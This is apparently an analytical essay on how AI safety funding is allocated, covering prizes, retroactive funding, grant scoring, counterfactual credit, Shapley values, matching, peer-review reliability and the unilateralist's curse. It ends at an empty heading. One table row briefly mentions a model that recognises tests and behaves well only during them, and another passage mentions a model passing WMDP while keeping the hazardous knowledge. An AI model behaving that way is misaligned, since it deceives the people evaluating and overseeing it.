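The prize saves the donor $4.7 million by moving that cost to the teams. A company might accept the risk because it could sell the tool, and a wealthy engineer might enjoy the contest. A small nonprofit probably couldn't enter unless a donor paid its costs, and that donor would have to decide which teams to back.

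For the teams to break even on average, the prize would need to be about $16.5 million. The donor's average cost would then be $12 million, the same as for the grants. So the $100 million that teams spent competing for the $10 million Ansari prize shows that the contest was attractive, not that society got the spacecraft cheaply. The prize could still be better value if the donor didn't know which teams to fund, or if teams worked harder because only success paid. Grants are better suited to problems that nobody can afford to work on unpaid, and a grantmaker can also look for a founder, as *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* recommends.

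### Advance commitments and retroactive funding

An advance market commitment supports continuing supply, while a prize usually rewards the first success. Donors describe a product and promise to top up the price buyers pay for it. Companies decide whether to invest, and independent experts check whether their products qualify. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. By 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and, by one estimate, saved about 700,000 lives.

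For AI safety, donors could subsidise independent audits. If an audit costs $500,000 and AI companies will pay only $200,000, donors could promise the other $300,000 for each of the first 100 audits, at a total cost of $30 million. Auditors would then have a reason to hire and train staff before they had customers. But the subsidy would work only if companies wanted audits. When donors made the 2007 vaccine commitment, a vaccine for rich countries already existed and health agencies wanted to buy it.

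Retroactive funding requires no precise description in advance, because people do the work first and a funder later decides what it was worth and pays them. A commenter on Kim's post argued that everyone should switch to this method because it's much easier to tell whether someone did good work than to predict whether they will. A researcher who cannot wait for the money could sell an investor a share of any later payment. Such a share is often called an impact certificate.

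Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of producing, after two years, something worth paying for. An investor who wants a 10% annual return needs 50,000 × 1.1² ÷ 0.2 = $302,500 for each success, or $605,000 if the investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the funder will pay as promised. Funding five such projects in advance would cost $250,000 and produce one success on average. Retroactive funding is therefore worth the extra cost only if investors choose better than grantmakers would, or find people whom grantmakers would miss. It also needs a funder with a large budget and a believable promise to pay.

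Lightcone Commons has a small version of this in its rule for refilling the budgets of people who fund projects early. A large funder that decides to expand a project could repay the project's first donors in the same way. The funder would have to assess the project anyway, and the early donors would take the risk of choosing it.

### Which safety results a funder could pay for

Safety research has no common measure as clear as whether a driverless car crossed the desert or how many vaccine doses a clinic gave. Some results are easy to check, but they tend to be several steps away from lower risk.

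| Result | How a judge could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of a published experiment | Rerun the code and compare the findings | Whether the finding matters |
| A tool that finds hidden flaws in models | Try it on models with secretly planted flaws | Natural flaws that look different from planted ones |
| An audit service | Compare it with a published standard | Companies choosing the most lenient auditor that qualifies |
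| Advice that leads to a safer law | Compare the advice with the law | Whether the law would have passed anyway |
| A model that won't deceive its developers | No agreed test | A model that recognises the test and behaves well only there |

The first two rows suit bounties of perhaps $50,000 to $500,000, and funders could offer many of them without predicting who will succeed. But someone still has to choose results worth having and write rules that are hard to cheat. A badly written rule could do more damage than a badly chosen grant, since several teams might spend years on the wrong target. For example, a prize for the lowest score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that a Manifund regrantor paid for, could go to a method that makes a model fail those questions but leaves it able to use the knowledge in other ways.

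Results-based payment therefore looks most promising for tools, replications and other technical work with a clear end point. The items in the last two rows are closer to what donors ultimately want, but they would require a funder to rely on judgement both before and after the work. A funder judging afterwards would at least have more evidence.

### Whether funders should score proposals

Funders could also define success more clearly when they make ordinary grants. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, ran out of money in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but doubted its political skills. Longview Philanthropy said it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund had mostly relied on what people in Washington said. None of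 these explanations included a score or a target that CAIP had missed.

CAIP's director argued that funders judge proposals too informally. He thought grantmakers with research backgrounds could favour research over advocacy without noticing, and he found nobody on five funders' AI safety teams who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. He had lost his own funding, so he was hardly neutral, but he had also run formal grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties.

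In those competitions, the funder published its goals, budget and scoring rules before anyone applied. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the organisers averaged their marks. Applicants could then see everyone's scores. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but to let grantmakers overrule a score if they wrote down why. He estimated that this would cost a large funder about half a percent of the money it grants.

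Funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them as a whole. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives similar criteria, and the fund's grantmakers score proposals from −5 to +5. The Long-Term Future Fund used the same scale and at one point required an average score of 2.9. A fund can use a single score to compare proposals, but applicants can't learn from it what to improve.

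Some grantmakers publish their preferences instead. *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* favours cheap public guides because they are useful in many situations and unlikely to fail. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* explains that its author is interested only in work that might delay or prevent a loss of human control over AI far more capable than people. These statements help applicants decide whom to approach, and they take far less work to produce than a full scoring system.

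One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase points. If a funder rewarded meetings with Congress, groups could arrange hundreds of meetings with junior staff who have no influence. CAIP's director replied that a funder could score the meetings' quality too, and that few applicants would bother to cheat a detailed set of rules for a million-dollar grant. Another fund manager had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe, but came to find such estimates too difficult and mostly relied on best guesses.

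Much of the discussion in the comments was about hiring. Habryka wrote that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, and that part-timers take as long to assess, do perhaps a quarter of the work and leave sooner. Another commenter thought funders could already measure the progress of advocacy in much more detail than the director had implied. The director agreed that he had put it too strongly, and suggested counting favourable press coverage, endorsements from Congressional offices and edits to bills. In another discussion of CAIP, someone pointed out that outsiders cannot easily see whether a group is offending officials or taking attention away from better groups.

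A funder that used points would also have to decide how much each criterion matters. Suppose CAIP scored 8 out of 10 for policy ideas and 4 for political skill, while a rival scored 5 and 6. With equal weights, CAIP wins by 6 to 5.5. If political skill counts for 70% of the score, the rival wins by 5.7 to 5.2. If the funder had published its weights, CAIP would have known before it applied that it needed better lobbyists, and others could have argued that the funder had the balance wrong.

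## What would have happened without the intermediary, and who gets the credit

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money after the main AI safety funders turned it down, so a large enough grant from any of them would probably have kept it open. The effect of a grant that funders do make is harder to judge, because nobody sees what the grantee would have done without the money. An intermediary can take credit only for the difference its grant made, and estimating that difference involves a lot of guesswork.

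### What the grantee might have done anyway

Suppose an intermediary gives a researcher $100,000 for a project worth 100 units of value. If it had refused, the researcher might have found no money and taken another job. Another funder might have paid, straight away or a year later. Or the researcher might have worked unpaid in the evenings and finished part of the project. The table uses the assumption from the earlier example of hiring a grantmaker that a year's delay reduces the value by 20%. The other figures are invented.

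| Without the grant | Chance | Value of the project anyway | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever funds it | 40% | 0 | 100 |
| Another funder pays a year later | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| Another funder pays straight away | 20% | 100 | 0 |
| The researcher works unpaid | 10% | 40 | 60 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives 40 + 6 + 0 + 6 = 52, so the intermediary could claim about half of the project's value. To find the net gain, it would also have to subtract the good its $100,000 could have done elsewhere and add any good that another funder did with the money it saved.

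GiveWell, which mainly evaluates global health charities, publishes guesses like these. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) estimated a 70% chance that the next malaria-medicine programme on one charity's list would go unfunded without that charity. For the Against Malaria Foundation's next bednet distribution, the estimate was only 40%, because more funders pay for bednets. GiveWell had some evidence for this, since other funders had paid for some of the distributions that the foundation considered but did not fund. It still warned that these estimates relied on more guesswork than most of its analysis.

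### When one grant replaces another

Funder displacement happens when one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same project. GiveWell (2024) compares it to a wedding registry, where other guests spend their money on something else if a great-aunt has already bought the toaster.

Suppose a regrantor gives $100,000 to a new research group. Without that grant, a foundation would have given the group $60,000. The group is only $40,000 better off, but the foundation still has its $60,000. If the foundation spends that money on another project that does 80% as much good per dollar, the regrantor's grant has added the equivalent of $40,000 + 0.8 × $60,000 = $88,000. If the foundation never spends the money, the grant has added only $40,000.

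Displacement therefore does little harm when the other funder has good alternatives and time to find them. Founders Pledge has used a model that assumes the displaced money goes to the best project still available. This assumption is reasonable for a well-staffed funder, but less so for one with too few grantmakers.

A grant can also draw in money from other funders. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The first charity can count the extra nets, but has to subtract the good the $400,000 would have done elsewhere. If that money would have done half as much good elsewhere, the charity's total contribution is equivalent to $1.2 million spent on bednets. GiveWell (2011) was wary of large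 claims of this kind, because a funder that is paying most of a project's cost may have wanted the project anyway and may be counting your gift as money that it drew in.

Manifund prefers little-known grantees partly because its donors do not want to replace Open Philanthropy's money, although it allows for cases where Open Philanthropy cannot fund a good project or has misjudged one (Manifund, 2025). It also discounts some of its own successes, calling its grants to Apollo Research "less exciting" than some others because they followed $2 million from larger funders.

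### Manifund's return on Timaeus

Manifund gives itself much more credit for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. In August 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 for a six-month research project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in two grants in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

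Manifund (2026) asks what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund allows that Geoffrey Irving, one of the other founders, may deserve much of the credit, so it attributes only 20% of the grant to Timaeus. The calculation then goes as follows:

- 20% of $160 million is $32 million.
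- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so $32 million is a 53-fold return.
- Manifund's $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million.
- Manifund's regranting budget since the programme began comes to $5.2 million, so this one investment would more than repay it.

The answer depends heavily on the 20%, and also on how much of the $160 million arrives. According to Resolution, the grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power it needs.

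| Share credited to Timaeus | Manifund's stake, full $160M | Manifund's stake, $108M base only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1M | $12.9M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $5.15M |
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.6M |
| 5% | $1.9M | $1.3M |
| Share needed to repay $5.2M | 13.6% | 20.2% |

At 5%, the stake is worth well under half of the budget. Even at Manifund's own 20%, the base alone leaves it slightly short.

The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that each year's donors buy the same share of Timaeus, but in a real company each later round shrinks the earlier investors' shares. If the company sold 20% of itself in each of three more rounds, the 2023 investors would keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million. With the full $160 million and a 20% attribution, the stake repays the budget only if the company sells less than about 12% in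 each round.

A larger problem is that the return measures another intermediary's later grant. Coefficient's $160 million pays for work that Resolution has yet to do, so the return would still be 53-fold if that work achieved nothing. The figure shows that the regrantors found people whom Coefficient later funded on a large scale. That is a useful skill, but it lowers the risk from AI only if Coefficient was also right to fund them.

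Manifund also picked Timaeus after learning how much Resolution had received. Comparing the stake with the whole budget partly corrects for this, because it values every other regrant at zero. But many people made early grants in 2023, and whoever had backed the eventual recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant could have published a similar calculation, so one success cannot show whether the regrantors were skilful or lucky.

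### How much Timaeus needed the first grant

According to the original Manifund proposal, Timaeus had not secured any other funding. It had already sent similar but broader requests to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's faster funding round. SFF agreed within a few months. Timaeus dates its planning to June 2023, before the regrantors paid. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the money let the group start "months earlier than we otherwise would have." Without that money, Timaeus would most likely have started anyway, but later.

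Manifund also thinks public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. If so, the regrant led to some of the later funding. Hubinger was one of Timaeus's advisers, so he knew the project well but was not an independent judge of it.

Timaeus later managed without most of the money it requested through Manifund for a second project. Hoogland (2026) wrote in his closing report that it asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Timaeus did not try to complete all four parts of the project, partly because of the shortfall and partly because its research priorities had changed. The AI Security Institute, Coefficient and SFF helped cover the rest of its costs. But by then Timaeus had published results, so it was easier to fund than in August 2023.

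If the first grant brought everything forward by three months, it avoided losing about 5.4% of the value (1 − 0.8^0.25, at the same 20% a year). If $32 million is a fair measure of that value, the grant was worth about $1.7 million, which is twelve times what the regrantors paid but only a third of the $5.2 million budget.

The regrant was worth more if there was also a chance that Timaeus would never have started without it. On the same figures, its value exceeds the whole budget if that chance was above about 11%. So the regrant could have been excellent even if Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere. But this assumes that the founders and their later funders would otherwise have done nothing of value, and it still measures value by the size of Coefficient's grant.

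### When several supporters claim the same result

The 2023 regrantors, SFF, Coefficient and the founders could each argue that Resolution would not exist in its present form without them. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey Savoie, 2018) warned about this problem in effective altruism. Savoie imagined someone who hears of the movement from one organisation, signs pledges with two more and then gives $1,000 to a charity that GiveWell recommends. If each of the four organisations spent $500 persuading that person, each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

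Something similar could easily happen in AI safety. A researcher might take a BlueDot course, then join MATS, then work for a group that Coefficient funds. All three organisations could list the researcher as a success, and because Coefficient funds BlueDot and MATS too, it could count the same person three times across its own grants.

Savoie suggested that organisations publish their methods, calculate impact in similar ways and let outsiders check the results. He compared the problem to one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams counted deaths from different diseases. In one country, the deaths attributed to the four biggest killers added up to more than the total number of deaths.

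It is a mistake to add up separate claims of impact, because the sum need not equal what the parties achieved together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that if a donor, a recruiter and a charity evaluator are all necessary for a gift, each can truthfully say that the gift would not have happened without them. Each claim compares the real world with one in which only that party is missing. To find what all three achieved together, one has to compare the real world with one in which all three are missing.

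The right comparison for a donor depends on whether the other spending would happen anyway. A commenter on Savoie's post imagined that GiveWell spends $6 on research and another group spends $6 promoting it, which together raise $10. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor who pays for the promotion turns $6 into $10. A donor who has to pay for both spends $12 to raise $10 and should keep the money. A small donor to MATS can usually assume that the rest of the field's work would happen anyway, but Coefficient often cannot, because it helps fund so much of it.

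Another commenter, who worked at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thought it was rare for every party to be fully necessary. The commenter said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the credit for a person's change of plan. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change anyway, six months to four years later.

A commenter from Founders Pledge tried asking policy groups how much credit they deserved for a new law. The groups gave answers such as 40%, which the commenter found hard to interpret. Asking when the law would have passed without them worked better. That question is still difficult, but a group can answer it with evidence, such as how many votes the bill already had.

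### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Some people prefer to divide the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory. Each party's share is the average value it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined.

Suppose a donor, an intermediary and a researcher together produce work worth 120. Without the intermediary, the donor and the researcher would have produced work worth 60, perhaps because they would have met later. No other pair would have produced anything, and neither would any of the three alone.

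| Order of joining | Donor adds | Intermediary adds | Researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, intermediary, researcher | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Donor, researcher, intermediary | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Intermediary, donor, researcher | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Intermediary, researcher, donor | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher, donor, intermediary | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Researcher, intermediary, donor | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 20 | 50 |

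The averages add up to 120, the value of the work. If each party instead claimed everything that would have been lost without it, the donor and the researcher would claim 120 each and the intermediary 60. Those claims would add up to 300, two and a half times the value of the work.

Sempere argues that Shapley values also lead to better decisions. Two donors with $1,000 each could jointly fund a project worth 15, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 and may prefer it, even though the separate projects total 20. With Shapley values, each donor gets only 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones. The method also helps when either of two funders would have paid for a project alone. Neither made a difference individually, but the project needed one of them, so Shapley values give each half the credit. A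 later post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the method "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation.

Critics object that a share of the credit can be a poor guide to action. Suppose the intermediary in the table costs 30 to run. Its Shapley value is only 20, so it looks like a waste of money, but closing it would save 30 and lose 60. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives a more extreme example, in which someone could spend $2 to tip a project into success and produce $1 billion of benefits. If that person deserves only a billionth of the credit, the action looks worth $1, and someone who followed the method strictly would let the project fail.

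The order of decisions matters too. If one of Sempere's donors has already paid half the cost of the joint project, the other should complete it, because that adds 15 while a separate project adds only 10. Shapley values can handle this if the calculation treats the first payment as fixed, but someone has to decide which choices are still open. The same post responds to the two-donor example by arguing that a donor who reasons carefully about counterfactuals would include the effect on the other donor and so coordinate anyway. A commenter accepted this in theory but said organisations leave that effect out of their actual impact calculations.

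The results also depend on who counts as a separate party. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if ten government agencies count separately. The shares of credit for an AI safety grant would likewise depend on whether Coefficient and Good Ventures counted as one party or two. The calculation also becomes unwieldy as the number of parties grows, because ten parties can form 1,023 groups and someone has to guess what each group would have achieved.

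Shapley values are most useful for checking reports after the event, to see whether several intermediaries have together claimed more than they achieved. A donor deciding whether to keep an intermediary running should ask what would be lost if it closed, and whether the other parties would change their plans.

### When one donor's dollar releases another's

Matching raises the same problem before anyone has given money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its best grantees want less than half of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so $1 from another funder can release about $1 from Good Ventures, even without a formal matching offer.

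Suppose a group could use $10 million and will accept at most half of its income from Good Ventures. If other donors give $3 million, Good Ventures can add $3 million, for a total of $6 million. A new gift of $500,000 then lets Good Ventures add another $500,000, bringing the total to $7 million. But if other donors have already given $6 million, Good Ventures can fill the remaining $4 million without reaching the limit. A new gift of $500,000 then only replaces $500,000 from Good Ventures, and the total stays at $10 million.

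The same gift can therefore release a dollar from Good Ventures or displace one that another donor would have given. Before relying on the claim, a donor would need to know that the grantee's limit is what stops Good Ventures from giving more, that Coefficient wants to recommend more, and that no other donor is about to fill the gap. The amount released also depends on the limit. If the group would take at most a third of its income from Good Ventures, each outside dollar would release 50 cents.

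Each dollar that Good Ventures releases as a match is also a dollar it would otherwise have given to another project. Suppose the grantee does g times as much good per dollar as that project. A new donor's dollar then puts $2 into the grantee, worth 2g, and takes $1 from the other project, worth 1, for a net value of 2g − 1. If the two projects are equally good, g is 1 and the match adds nothing to the value of the donor's own dollar.

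Coefficient Giving also says it can typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. For a one-for-one match to achieve this by itself, the grantee would have to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the project that loses the money. Coefficient gives other reasons for the figure, such as groups that Good Ventures will not fund and European policy groups that benefit from having European donors. These reasons are plausible, but Coefficient does not publish the calculation, and it was using the figure to attract donors.

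Good Ventures and its advisers have struggled for years with how to respond to other people's gifts. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considered having Good Ventures wait until the end of the giving season and fill whatever gaps remained at GiveWell's recommended charities. That would have funded the charities fully, but every small gift would have reduced what Good Ventures gave. Matching each gift would have encouraged small donors, but it would have let their choices determine how much Good Ventures gave to each charity. GiveWell settled on having Good Ventures pay for all of the most urgent costs and roughly half of the other good opportunities, whatever other people did, but dropped this approach in 2016.

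Splitting the cost avoids displacement in the first year, but not necessarily afterwards. Suppose a charity's unfilled gap carries over each year, and the large funder again pays half of what remains. A $1 gift this year shrinks next year's gap by $1, so the funder gives 50 cents less next year. By the year after, the funder has given 75 cents less in total, and the charity has gained only 25 cents from the gift.

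A formal match needs the same scrutiny. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million, partly to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Donors had filled the match by December, according to EA Funds. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on worse projects, those donors did more good than they could have with their gifts alone. If it would have given the fund the same amount anyway, the match added nothing to the good their gifts did.

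## Whether intermediaries choose better projects than donors would

Even a grant that replaces nobody else's money does little good if it goes to a poor project. In the earlier example of a round with a 5% fee, the intermediary had to choose projects 5% better than the donors would have chosen. To test properly whether intermediaries choose better, someone would have to show the same proposals to grantmakers and donors, fund some that only one side liked, and compare the results years later. No controlled study of this kind is known in AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from science funding, where agencies have kept scores and results for more than a hundred thousand grants.

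### How often expert judges agree

If experts can tell good proposals from bad ones, two experts who read the same proposal should usually judge it similarly. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a recreation of the review process at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The 43 reviewers judged 25 real applications and showed no agreement about quality, either in their scores or in their written comments. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

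All 25 applications had already won NIH funding, which makes agreement between reviewers harder to find. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across all applications, and reviewers' errors add a variance of 2. Quality then accounts for 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, of the variance in scores. If the variance in quality among funded applications is only 0.2, quality accounts for 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or 9%, of the variance in their scores, even though the reviewers are just as good. The experiment is therefore evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but it didn't test whether they can tell strong ones from weak ones.

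*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers the whole range, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Depending on the funder, differences between applications explained 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores. The rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances of the review.

Averaging several reviewers' scores gives a more reliable result. If one review has a reliability of r, the average of n independent reviews has a reliability of nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). At the Norwegian Research Council, r was 0.23, so three reviews give 0.47, and it takes eleven to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The other three funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviews. The four funders averaged between three and five reviews per application.

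Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Reviewers with greater responsibility for examining an application disagreed roughly 6% less. Very little of the disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently out of step, so replacing or retraining a few people would not have fixed it.

Reviewers seem to agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. The cut-off explains part of this gap, because only scores from 1.0 to 1.9 on a five-point scale counted as fundable. Two reviewers could easily score a strong application on opposite sides of that line, but could disagree widely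 about a weak one and both still reject it.

Reviewers agree more in some programmes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a large EU research programme, even before they discussed the proposals, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. But reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score can agree closely and still be unable to tell which ones to fund.

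### Whether scores predict results

Judges can agree and still be wrong, so a better test is whether the projects they prefer turn out well. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants judged by the same panel in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, so the panels had apparently noticed something that the applicants' records did not show.

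*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds applications outside that range. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded half of these grants by score, a grant from the more highly cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

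The two findings are compatible because results vary so much between grants. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point was worth about 9.6 citations. Choosing the better-scoring half of their grants instead of a random half would raise the average score by about five points, which adds about 48 citations per grant, or roughly a sixth of the average. A donor making one grant would not notice this difference, but a funder making 200 might, and the gain would more than cover a 5% fee.

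That estimate probably overstates how well the panels judged proposals. Newer grants tended to have better scores, and papers in general collected more citations over the period, so part of the link between scores and citations may not reflect the panels' judgement. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, that found little evidence on the effects of grant peer review.

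Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers pick out the best fifth of applications and then choose among them at random or by the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* argues for a similar lottery, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would be a poor way to allocate $160 million to a new organisation, but it could suit an AI safety programme with hundreds of requests for small sums, where ranking similar proposals may take more staff time than it is worth.

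### Backing people for longer

Funders can also avoid some of the work of ranking projects by choosing a person and letting them choose the projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and results defined in advance. The institute's scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects.

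The scientists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of funding. The study adjusted for their past achievements, but the institute may have spotted promise that those records missed. The institute could also judge its scientists on long records, which many first-time applicants for AI safety grants lack. The study therefore supports long, flexible grants more for established researchers than for newcomers, who can use a short first grant to build a record.

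### What carries over to AI safety

Strong proposals are probably hard to rank in AI safety too. If anything, grantmakers there have less to learn from, because medical researchers can at least count citations and patents, while nobody can observe how much a grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

AI safety applicants may also be easier to tell apart than NIH applicants. A funder may receive one proposal from a student with no research experience and another from a team that has already found serious flaws in AI models. When quality varies more, the same judges' ratings become more reliable, as in the variance example. This should help a funder reject weak applications, but not choose between strong ones.

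The NIH studies don't cover the rest of a grantmaker's job, such as improving plans and finding founders, and they don't compare experts with donors. Even a weak expert ranking might help a donor who would otherwise choose at random, but it might not help one who knows the field well. The evidence from science funding therefore supports using experts to screen proposals, but it can't show that an intermediary chooses better projects than a particular donor would.

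Finally, an unsuccessful medical grant usually just wastes money, whereas some AI safety grants could speed up AI development. Funders therefore have to consider how many people can approve a grant on their own, as well as how good each person's judgement is.

### When one approval is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one of them had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

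*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. The problem arises even if they are all unbiased and want the best outcome. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

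In their model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

If five independent funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them backs it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But having several funders also makes it less likely that a good project is missed. If each funder has a 50% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that all five miss it is 3% (0.5⁵), compared with 50% for a single funder.

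Requiring more approvals reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

| Approvals needed from five funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 97% |
| Two | 8% | 81% |
| Three (a majority) | 1% | 50% |
| All five | 0.001% | 3% |

Requiring two approvals instead of one stops about 33 in every 100 harmful projects and about 16 in every 100 good ones. If harmful and good projects are equally common, the second approval is worthwhile when a harmful project does at least half as much harm as a good one does good. If there are ten good projects for every harmful one, a harmful project has to do nearly five times as much harm as a good one does good.

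The last row shows the curse in reverse. When everyone has to approve a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and good projects get rejected. Bostrom and colleagues describe vetoes this way and give the United Nations Security Council as an example.

### Whether funders should hold back

Funders can correct for the curse without a vote. Before funding a project that others could also fund, a funder can assume that their own estimate of its value is the highest, and ask how good the project would be if so. In one version of the model, in which harmful and beneficial projects are equally likely, someone deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

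*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people largely escape the unilateralist's curse if they allow for their own fallibility. But to do this, a funder has to guess how many others considered the project and why they turned it down. A rejection because of legal limits or a lack of staff is no evidence against a project, but the funder may not know that this was the reason.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many important advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have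 been too hostile to independent action, so encouraging more of it did good.

Whether that reply applies to AI safety depends on whether funders in the field are too cautious. Advocates of direct giving think they are, at least about politics and untested people. If so, an independent donor may be correcting a mistake the others share. This argument is weaker for projects that could speed up AI development, because a funder can back a rejected newcomer the next year but can't undo a dangerous discovery.

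### When funders think alike

All these figures assume that the five funders judge independently. Suppose instead that they all follow the same opinion in half of cases and judge separately in the other half. One approval is still enough for a project to get money.

| How often the five share one opinion | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 3% |
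| Half the time | 25% | 27% |
| Always | 10% | 50% |

When funders share opinions, fewer harmful projects get funded, but a good project that one funder misses is more likely to go unfunded. If five funders agreed completely, they would choose the same projects as a single funder.

Majority votes also catch fewer mistakes when people think alike. When the five judge independently, a majority approves a harmful project less than 1% of the time, but this rises to about 5% if they share one opinion half the time. Approval from three friends who read the same post is therefore weaker evidence than approval from three people who judged independently, and AI safety funders often have friends and sources in common.

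Discussion can produce agreement without making judgements more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel might have made quite different choices.

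### Sharing information and allowing vetoes

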